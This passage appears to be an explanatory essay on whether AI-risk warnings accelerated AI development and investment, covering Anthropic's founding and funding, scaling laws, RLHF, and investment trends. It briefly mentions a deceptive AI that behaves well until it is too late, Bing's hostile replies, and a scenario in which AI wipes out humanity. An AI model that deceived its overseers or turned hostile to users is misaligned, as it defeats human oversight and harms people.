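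Several of Anthropic's founders led the work on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020 and later developed into ChatGPT. Critics within the AI safety movement accuse them of speeding AI up twice, first at OpenAI and then as its competitor. In 2025 one critic called the founders "moderate accelerationists".

The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, describes the split as a dispute about power as well as safety. The people who left thought Altman had let them argue about the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 after he had already decided both. Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed. They left quickly because their own research suggested the best models would keep getting more expensive to train, so it would soon be too late to start a competitor.

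### Who paid for Anthropic

In May 2021, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind, led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had given money to OpenAI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The company said it wanted to make large AI systems more reliable and easier to interpret, but the announcement did not give the investors' reasons. Moskovitz reportedly invested on the advice of Holden Karnofsky, who helped run his foundation and is married to Daniela Amodei.

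Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second funding round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and counts AI among the greatest threats to humanity. FTX supplied about $500 million, or 86% of the round, for non-voting shares. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time.

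The two rounds came to $704 million, more than five times what OpenAI's nonprofit had received by the end of 2021. Most of the money came from people who were worried about AI. Tallinn's usual reason for investing in AI companies is to displace investors who don't care about safety. That reason is more plausible for Anthropic than for DeepMind, because Anthropic's founders had just built GPT-3 and Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI. Ordinary investors would probably have given them something, though perhaps less, and would have wanted voting rights.

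Investors who feared AI paid for Anthropic's start, but their money was a small part of what it eventually raised. Ordinary investors took over soon after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Google invested $300 million about three months after the bankruptcy, going by dates a commenter recalled in the forum discussion *Anthropic core views on AI safety*. In spring 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that it would spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than any then available. Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024, more than 11 times Anthropic's first two rounds combined. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* gives a valuation of $380 billion about five years after the founding.

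Two later companies also had founders who had warned about AI. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter calling for a pause, and it raised $6 billion in a single round in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI that month and in June co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to protect its research from short-term commercial pressure. It raised $1 billion in September, before it had a product. Musk and Sutskever were already famous in the field, so these sums show little about whether their warnings attracted investors.

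### The argument for building at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need the most capable models because large models behave differently from small ones, sometimes in ways that nobody predicted, and because some safety methods work only on large models. It adds that if future models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", but thought that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying obsolete systems.

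Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground". Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a careful company that succeeds commercially can make its rivals compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

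Altman had assumed in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, and Anthropic's bet depends on the same assumption. That assumption was easier to defend by 2021, because GPT-3 had shown the industry what a large language model could do. But Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3. If that work helped make powerful AI inevitable, they cannot justify the work by saying powerful AI was inevitable, although they can still justify founding Anthropic that way.

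Warnings do not seem to have brought Amodei into AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he trained as a biologist and turned to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually speed up medical research. He became concerned about the risks soon afterwards and was working on them by 2016. He wrote this many years later, but if his account is right, the warnings affected what he did in AI more than whether he worked on it.

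### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In January 2020, a group at OpenAI that included Amodei, Jared Kaplan and two other future founders of Anthropic published scaling laws. These formulas describe how the loss falls as models get larger and train on more text with more computing power.

The relationship with computing power is the simplest. If developers choose the model's size well, the loss is roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing used in training. Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%.

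Investors could now predict this return, though it may look poor. A company could train several small models cheaply, draw a line through the results, and estimate how well a model 100 times larger would predict text before paying for it. The line does not show which useful skills better text prediction will bring, and Anthropic planned to study that uncertainty when it raised its second funding round. Still, the scaling laws gave people who could pay for very large language models evidence that the models would probably work, roughly as the MAUD report had done for the atomic bomb.

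Anthropic does not deny the connection. *Core views on AI safety* says that the company's future founders led the effort to train GPT-3, justified in part by the scaling results. It adds that the computing power used for the largest models was already growing about tenfold a year. Other researchers could see that trend, though they did not necessarily conclude that it should continue.

### Training from human feedback

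A model that has only learned to predict text will continue whatever it is given. If someone types a question, it may add more questions instead of an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns such a model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will like. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those the second model scores highly.

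Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, wanted it for safety research. Christiano (2023) writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he never expected the simple version to control very powerful AI, because people cannot always judge whether an action is good and a deceptive system might behave well until it is too late. He had in mind more elaborate methods, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought training from human judgements was impractically expensive, so he set out to show that it worked. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people rather than simulated feedback. Their first project taught simulated robots tricks such as backflips.

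This research also gave Amodei a reason to want larger language models. He told Hao in 2019 that his team needed a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. GPT-1 was too weak, so he worked with its main developer, Alec Radford, to train bigger ones. This is the clearest link in this history between fear of AI and faster AI progress, because Amodei wanted a more capable model for safety research.

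### The case that they sped AI up

OpenAI then trained GPT-3 at a scale few people had considered. At the time, researchers called a model large if it was trained on a few dozen chips. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000, and Amodei wanted to use them all. henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* quotes Hao's account, in which many OpenAI researchers doubted the idea would work and some wanted to scale up more gradually, but Amodei was adamant.

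By Hao's account, Amodei planned to build the model as fast as possible but delay its release, to give OpenAI time to make it safe before anyone caught up. The plan failed because he did not control the release. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies started asking for similar resources.

Hao also connects this work to Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Bill Gates was the last important sceptic at Microsoft, and OpenAI's robots and game-playing software had not impressed him. In April 2019 OpenAI's researchers showed him a larger version of GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, and he dropped his opposition. Microsoft was also afraid of falling behind Google, so it might have invested anyway, but the demonstration seems to have removed an obstacle.

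The blogger henryaj, writing in 2026 as a longtime member of the effective altruism movement, concludes that being right about AI may have been worse than being wrong, because people who dismissed the danger in 2015 at least did not build anything. He compares the founders with Szilard and suggests that they should have stuck to Szilard's original policy of secrecy for longer. He admits that he does not know what would have happened otherwise.

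The comparison supports secrecy less than he suggests, because Joliot's group was close behind Szilard and published anyway. Secrecy about scaling would have helped only if no other laboratory was about to make the same discovery.

The critics also give Amodei's circle too much credit. Radford, who developed the approach that all the GPT models used, had no particular connection with the safety movement. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design the models were based on. Within OpenAI, Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scale, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to take the biggest risk he could. All three might have supported a very large model without Amodei, although probably a somewhat later or smaller one.

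### How far ahead of its time GPT-3 was

GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates that this was 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. Cottier combined three rough estimates of when a model that used that much computing should have arrived.

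| Basis of the estimate | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 appeared | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training computation | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for a model that used ten times the average | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| A remark by a researcher at an AI safety lab | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The estimate based on the average trend contributes 7.5 of the 11 months. Cottier considered that estimate too late, since GPT-3 was one of the most expensive models of its time and such models are always ahead of the average. If we leave it out and keep the relative weights of the other two estimates, the result is about five months. The researcher's remark is also a weak basis for a number, so GPT-3 may have been only slightly early.

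Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. He could not tell whether they were responding to inside information, the published paper or the excitement that followed.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* shows that rivals were close behind OpenAI. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, only seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta released a model as good as GPT-3 to outside researchers in May 2022. By then, before ChatGPT existed, companies in South Korea, Israel and China had also trained comparable models. This makes it hard to accept the strongest version of Hao's argument, that nobody outside OpenAI would have built such models without ChatGPT to persuade them. She is probably right, though, that ChatGPT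 led to the really large investments.

However, Gopher is weaker evidence than it seems that rivals would have built the technology anyway, because DeepMind had help from the same group of safety researchers. Geoffrey Irving had led OpenAI's work on human feedback for language models before he moved to DeepMind in October 2019. Hao reports that Irving brought a memo from OpenAI arguing for larger language models. Irving told Cottier that people at DeepMind began to scale up soon after he arrived, partly for safety research, and that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push".

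Cottier thinks OpenAI was ahead mainly because it was willing to pay for more computing, which Google could easily have afforded. Google would surely have paid for it eventually, since its researchers were training larger models every few months and getting better results. A delay of a few months to two years without Amodei's group seems a reasonable guess, with the lower half of that range more likely.

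### A few days or $10 billion

Estimates of how much human feedback research sped AI up are much smaller. Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He calls them wild guesses, and he is estimating the harm done by his own work. They don't include the work of Amodei or the rest of OpenAI.

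Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that human feedback was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that its effect was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He raised his estimate by half after reading that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

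Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked almost as well as RLHF. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for its hostile replies in February 2023 and had apparently been trained without RLHF. But he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft trained it.

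Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they first appeared to. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so another $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted this and thought it might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than one week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had an overall effect of one to four weeks. Habryka thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and so would matter three to five times as much per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives roughly three to ten weeks.

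Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought someone probably would have, and that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would obviously have tried it or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided working on it if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would help companies sell AI. He added that the only other lab with a comparable system when ChatGPT came out was Anthropic, whose founders had come from OpenAI.

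These estimates are compatible with Cottier's, which concerned when one kind of model would appear, whereas Christiano and Habryka were estimating when AI would become powerful enough to transform the world. A model can arrive a year early without bringing everything after it forward by a year, because later models also depend on chips, data and money that may take just as long to accumulate. The investment figures are more relevant to whether warnings drew money into AI, and by those figures even ChatGPT added only a few percent to investment in 2023. But Habryka's total included much of what large technology companies spent on anything related to AI, and $10 billion was a much larger share of spending on the most capable models.

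### Safety research and restraint

Defenders of the movement argue that anyone who blames it for the AI labs must also credit it with the field of AI safety. Chris Olah, another founder of Anthropic, did much to create the study of what happens inside neural networks. People from the same circles founded organisations that test models for dangerous abilities and staffed government institutes that do the same. This is a good reply to the claim that the movement has done more harm than good, but it does not show that AI investment would have been just as high without the movement.

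How much credit the movement deserves for safety research also depends on what would have happened without it. Companies have commercial reasons to understand and control their products, so they might have paid for some of this research anyway. If Google would soon have built GPT-3 without Amodei, it might also have hired people to do safety research. But rivals had a stronger incentive to copy a profitable model than to copy research on dangers that might be decades away, so the movement probably had a proportionally larger effect on safety research than on AI capabilities.

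Christiano also thinks slower progress would have been less valuable than it sounds. Chips keep getting cheaper even if nobody trains large models, so a company that starts late can scale up much faster. He would rather reach dangerous AI when the largest training runs already cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion, because there would be less room for a sudden jump and researchers would have had longer to study systems resembling the dangerous ones. Critics reply that AI companies' orders paid for much of the growth in chip production, so a slower start would have left fewer and more expensive chips.

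Anthropic's best example of restraint is its first Claude model, which it trained in spring 2022 and decided to use for safety research instead of releasing to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. By holding Claude back, Anthropic gave up a large commercial opportunity and probably delayed the boom a little, since releasing it before ChatGPT might have started the race between Google and Microsoft several months earlier.

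Anthropic's restraint had ended by March 2023, when it began to offer Claude to customers on the grounds that the gap between it and other public models had narrowed. The company had also just lost its largest backer. In a discussion titled *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one participant reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities but not at the front, to avoid making the race worse. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as winning the race while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Amodei was by then calling for the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November he disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

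There is little evidence that Anthropic started a race to the top. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied the training of more capable models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published similar ones. But the British government had asked the leading companies for such policies ahead of its AI summit that autumn. Dubach points out more generally that pressure from regulators could explain why the companies' policies look alike. Anthropic may still have given the government the idea, since it was lobbying for these policies at the time.

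### A history without the early warners

In one thought experiment, a "quiet" timeline for AGI, Yudkowsky never influenced Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and no prominent scientist ever worried about AI. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Deep learning still succeeds in 2012 and Google still invents the transformer, but companies buy chips for AI years later than they did in reality. Cloud companies sell crude language models as dull office software, which becomes common in 2025. Hobbyists then discover that much larger models work much better, and the big companies quietly copy them. By early 2027 these companies have models more powerful than any that existed when the story was written, and they deploy them at once, with almost no safety research to draw on. The writer admits that a story is not evidence, but thinks it at least as plausible as the assumption that the world would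 have had more time without the warnings.

The story gains so little time because it assumes that demand from cryptocurrency and other uses keeps chip technology improving. It also assumes that, during the pandemic, European regulators push ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, into licensing its technology to other companies. As a result, factories can meet the demand when cloud companies want enormous numbers of chips. Without that assumed licence, and without years of orders from AI companies, factories might have needed several more years to catch up.

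It also matters when someone discovers scaling. In the story, this happens about five years after GPT-3 actually appeared, which fits Hao's view that OpenAI was unusual. If Google would have discovered it within a year or so, as Cottier's figures suggest, there would have been no long quiet period, and the people who warned early would have made less difference to both speed and safety.

The lack of safety research in the story depends on a much less plausible assumption, that nobody worries, not even people who might have become worried on their own. Hinton began to speak publicly about the danger in 2023, when chatbots were already impressive, and a similar chatbot in 2025 might have alarmed him just as much. Companies would also have struggled to sell models that insulted their customers, so some would probably have tried human feedback or something like it well before 2027. If a few scientists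 had noticed the danger in 2025, the slower start might have given them useful time.

The thought experiment is a defence of the early warners, but it implies that they accelerated investment. In the world without them, money goes into AI much more slowly at first, and the big companies take years longer to begin spending billions on their largest models.

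## AI investment after major risk publications

Yearly investment figures don't clearly show that public warnings about AI regularly drew in money. Private investment in AI fell in 2023, the year of the two best-known public warnings, and then more than doubled in 2025.

### Investment from 2013 to 2025

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks worldwide corporate investment in AI with data from the research firm Quid. The total covers private investment (such as venture capital), mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and share offerings. The table shows that total and, from 2017, private investment separately.

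| Year | Total, $bn | Change | Private, $bn | Change | Warnings | Technical and product events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | – | – | – | | Deep learning results (autumn) |
| 2013 | 14.6 | – | – | – | | |
| 2014 | 19.0 | +31% | – | – | *Superintelligence* (July) | |
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% | – | – | | |
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% | – | – | | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go (March) |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% | 25.7 | – | | Transformer (June) |
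| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% | 43.1 | +68% | | |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% | 58.2 | +35% | OpenAI withholds GPT-2 (February) | GPT-2 (February) |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% | 73.8 | +27% | | GPT-3 (May) |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% | 145.4 | +97% | | |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% | 113.0 | −22% | | ChatGPT (November) |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% | 104.3 | −8% | Pause letter (March); extinction statement (May) | GPT-4 (March) |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% | 151.5 | +45% | "Situational Awareness" (June) | OpenAI's o1 reasoning model (September) |
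| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% | 344.7 | +128% | *AI 2027* (April); *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September) | DeepSeek's R1 (January) |

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had no visible effect on AI investment. Total investment grew by 31% in 2014, 34% in 2015 and 33% in 2016. The number of newly funded AI companies barely changed, from 568 in 2014 to 572 in 2015, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). Growth increased in 2017, the year after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. But the figures begin in 2013, so we can't compare growth before and after the book. They also wouldn't reveal an effect as small as the founding of OpenAI, whose nonprofit received $133 million over several years.

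The 2023 warnings had far more prominent backers. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio both signed. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran the leading laboratories.

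Private AI investment fell by 22% in the year before these warnings and by 8% in the year they appeared, then rose by 45% the next year. The warnings might have contributed to this recovery, but their effect is hard to separate from the general fall in technology investment from its 2021 peak. That fall also obscured ChatGPT's effect. Total AI investment dropped by 21% in the year after ChatGPT's launch, although the launch is unlikely to have deterred investors.

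As Swoboda and colleagues noted, funding for generative AI, the kind of system the pause letter was about, nearly octupled in 2023. Other private AI investment must therefore have shrunk by roughly a quarter, though these figures come from different editions of the index and are not fully comparable. Investment was shifting towards the technology that people were warning about, but much of the money came before the letter. Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion, or about 40% of the year's total for generative AI. Google's $300 million investment in Anthropic also came before the letter.

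We could instead extend the earlier trend, as epidemiologists do, but the result depends almost entirely on which trend we choose, and neither of the two tried here is very believable. From 2017 to 2022 private investment grew by an average of about 34% a year. If it had continued at that rate, companies would have raised about $631 billion from 2023 to 2025. They actually raised $600 billion, or 5% less. If investment had instead kept falling by 22% a year, as it did in 2022, they would have raised only $209 billion, and the actual total was nearly three times that.

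The most striking growth in the table came in 2025, which also had two widely discussed warnings. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, in which AI takes over AI research and, in one of two endings, wipes out humanity. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the institute that Yudkowsky founded. Again, some of the largest deals came before the warnings. OpenAI announced a $40 billion round on 31 March, three days before *AI 2027* appeared, and Anthropic announced $13 billion on 2 September, two weeks before the book. These two deals account for more than a quarter of the year's increase.

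"Situational Awareness" appeared in June 2024, early enough to have had some influence on investment in 2025. But OpenAI's first reasoning model, released that September, and the fast-growing revenue that Stanford HAI describes at the leading AI companies could also have contributed. The number of newly funded AI companies rose by 71% in 2025, so the boom included many new companies as well as giant deals.

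The private investment figures leave out a large part of AI spending. They cover only companies that have raised more than $1.5 million, and Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) explains that they exclude public funding and listed companies' spending on their own research and data centres. Google's plan to spend $40 billion in Texas, announced in November 2025, would not count. If a warning had persuaded Google's directors that AI would soon become enormously powerful, most of the resulting spending would not appear in these figures.

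Daily prices allow a finer test than yearly totals. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. In theory, people who expect to become much richer, or to die, have less reason to save, which should push long-term interest rates up. The paper found that long-term yields instead tended to fall after releases and stayed lower for weeks. This may mean that investors came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely.

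This is an event study of products rather than warnings, and the same method would be hard to apply to the 2023 letter. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only eight days earlier. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded, so a researcher would have to use companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, whose share prices also respond to many other things.

### "Situational Awareness" and its fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner provides the clearest direct link between a warning and an investment. In June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him, the young researcher published a long series of essays called "Situational Awareness". The Free Press describes it as a warning that AI posed the most important national security challenge since the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner predicted that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and be smarter than his readers by the end of the decade.

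The essays also gave unusually strong signs that advanced AI was feasible. Aschenbrenner wrote that boardroom plans had grown from $10 billion computing clusters to trillion-dollar ones within a year, and that companies were scrambling for every available power contract and electrical transformer. Readers with no interest in national security could still use these claims to decide what to invest in.

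Aschenbrenner himself treated his Situational Awareness essays as a reason to invest. He started a hedge fund of the same name, whose first backers were the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. According to its filings, the fund first took investors' money on 1 November 2024, five months after he published the essays. Fortune (2026) found that it was investing more in electricity and computing power than in the companies that build AI models. Its largest reported holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. It also owned shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and in the bitcoin miner Cipher Mining.

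Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that the fund had more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. The table's figures for its later size use different measures and are not directly comparable.

| Date | Measure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Reported US holdings | $255 million |
| End of September 2025 | Reported US holdings | $4.1 billion |
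| End of March 2026 | Reported US holdings, 72% of them options | $13.7 billion |
| Before the crash of July 2026 | Fund size | more than $20 billion, or $45 billion |
| End of July 2026 | Fund size | about $10 billion |
| November 2026 | Fund size | more than $10 billion |

The fund's reported holdings exaggerate its growth. Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP*, which compiles the filings, shows the holdings rising by about $8.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Options account for the whole increase, and the shares the fund owned were worth slightly less than before. Such filings value an option at the market value of the shares it covers, which can be many times what the fund paid for the option.

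Two newspapers give different figures for the fund's peak. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* cites the *Financial Times* for "more than $20bn", while Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, gives $45 billion. She also reports that the fund lost 67% in July and survived with $10 billion. If both of those figures are right, and investors withdrew nothing that month, the fund started July with about $30 billion. The $45 billion may include borrowed money.

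Borrowing explains much of both the rise and the fall. Roytburg cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. In late July, traders worried about AI spending without clear returns pushed memory-chip stocks down by as much as 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to pay them, and its sales pushed prices down further. Ken Griffin's firm Citadel eventually bought most of the listed holdings at a discount of more than 10%. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) report in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that the Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed major banks in August about the fund's trading, though such an inquiry does not imply wrongdoing.

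The Situational Awareness fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year by the end of September (Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*). It must therefore have grown more than fivefold in the first half of the year.

These gains are a poor measure of how much money the essays attracted. By March 2026 the fund had sold interests worth about $1.8 billion to fewer than 100 investors. This is less than 0.4% of the private investment in AI in 2024 and 2025, and some of those investors would surely have invested in AI without Aschenbrenner. The fund also bought mostly listed shares, so that money went to the shares' previous owners. Higher share prices make it easier for a company to raise money, but this effect is indirect.

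The fund's stake in Anthropic connects it more directly to frontier AI. Hedgeweek estimates the stake at $5 billion, about half of what the fund managed in November 2026. If Aschenbrenner bought the shares from Anthropic, he helped pay for its research. Buying them from earlier investors would have helped only indirectly, by making such investments easier to sell.

Aschenbrenner's essays may have had a larger effect on readers who never joined his fund. Fortune (2025) reports that technology executives, investors and policymakers treated him as a prophet in private discussions. It also quotes critics, including several former OpenAI colleagues, who thought he was a lucky novice with no record in finance who had repackaged hype as a hedge fund pitch. His prediction about college graduates has held up well, so "hype" is the wrong word for it, though an accurate forecast can also help sell a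 fund, probably more than a false one would.

### What investors say

On 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner sent his investors a letter of more than 160 pages, in which he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and said that most of today's companies would lose their value on the way. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028*, also quotes his promise about risk to the fund: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never".

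Anthropic gave potential investors a similar forecast in spring 2023. According to TechCrunch, which obtained the pitch, the company wrote that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This forecast of power and profit overlaps with the warnings, because a machine that can do most work might also be hard to control, but an investor could accept the forecast and ignore the risk.

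Some of the biggest investors reject the warnings. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has backed many AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World* a week after the extinction statement. He called fear of AI a moral panic and suggested that some executives wanted regulation to protect them from competitors. He thought the greatest risk was that China would come to dominate AI, and he saw that rivalry, rather than the dangers described in the warnings, as a reason to build it.

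Investors may not know, or admit, what first drew their attention to AI. Someone might hear about it from an alarming headline, try ChatGPT, and later remember only ChatGPT. But the investors who named fear of AI as their reason, such as Tallinn and Musk, mostly invested early and supplied fairly small sums. Later investors have publicly cited mostly markets, customers and competitors.

### When a company warns about its own product

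A company that calls its own product dangerous has more to gain from the attention than an outside critic does. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused the company of spreading hype and fear.

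OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages during 2019. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, partly to show how easily other people could make one. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Withholding the model had made it more interesting, as in Bostrom's story about *Spycatcher*.

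Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI five months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and warned that it could be dangerous. Microsoft's fear of falling behind Google and a private demonstration of the model to Bill Gates explain the investment better than the warning does. The demonstration would have been just as impressive without the warning.

In April 2026, Anthropic made the more costly decision to withhold a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected organisations, including large technology companies, so that they could repair their systems first. These organisations could check the warning by running the model on their own software, which newspaper readers could not do with GPT-2.

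Anthropic's warning about Mythos had commercial value. A bank that learns an AI can break into its systems has a strong reason to want that AI, or at least to buy protection from the company that built it. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion early in the year, and by November it was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in its share sale. But its business was growing very fast anyway, and Mythos's capabilities would have made it valuable without any warning. Unlike an ordinary advertisement, the warning also came with restrictions on Mythos that cost Anthropic sales.

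### Is alarm a form of advertising?

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but recasts the promised benefits as dangers. He argued that such critics spread the company's message and neglect more ordinary problems. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues similarly accused the pause letter's backers of fearmongering and AI hype.

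Vinsel's argument depends on the claims being inflated. A critic who exaggerates the danger of a useless product is advertising it, but an accurate warning about a powerful product may be useful even if it also advertises the product. By 2026, AI systems could do many things that skeptics had dismissed as hype a few years earlier. That weakens the charge of exaggeration but leaves open whether the warnings attracted money.

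Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge of fear-mongering in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website for their book. They argue that executives' motives cannot settle how a very intelligent machine would behave, and that the danger could be real or imaginary whether or not talking about it is profitable. They also say that they and others were warning about AI years before the companies existed, with no product to sell. By their account, they told Musk and Altman before OpenAI's founding that the idea was foolish and would probably increase the danger, and they advised Amodei against scaling up AI before he joined OpenAI.

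They also argue that companies routinely play the danger down. When Altman addressed Congress in May 2023, he left out the threat to humanity's existence that he had written about in 2015, and listed concerns such as privacy, children's safety and disinformation. The omission would be odd if talk of extinction were simply good for business, although senators, unlike investors, can regulate a company. Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks later, so he evidently did not avoid the subject in public. OpenAI's founders had also left extinction out when they drafted their appeal to researchers in 2015. Executives seem to mention extinction to some audiences but not others, which suggests they see drawbacks in it as well as benefits.

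Yudkowsky and Soares's reply convincingly defends their sincerity and the argument that AI is dangerous, but it does not show that their warnings had no effect on investment. Their story about OpenAI illustrates the problem, because the people they spoke to took the danger seriously and then did what Yudkowsky and Soares had advised against.

### Anthropic's training delay

A warning is harder to dismiss as advertising when the company issuing it slows its own work. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better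 filters against misuse, and planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make AI more capable.

The AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. A small effect is plausible, since Anthropic continued its smaller experiments during the delay and its competitors did not have to stop. Pausing releases may have cost the company more, because it gave up sales to customers who could go elsewhere.

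A delay of two to three days is also small compared with the effects people have attributed to single products. Christiano estimated the effect of ChatGPT's release at one to four weeks. By these rough figures, Anthropic would have to repeat its delay at least twice, and perhaps a dozen times, to offset that release.

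## Governments: from AI risk reports to national AI programmes

Anthropic could delay only its own training, but a government that takes a warning about AI seriously can restrain or fund a whole industry. Since 2016 governments have done some of both, and have committed far more money to building AI than to making it safe.

### China's plan of 2017

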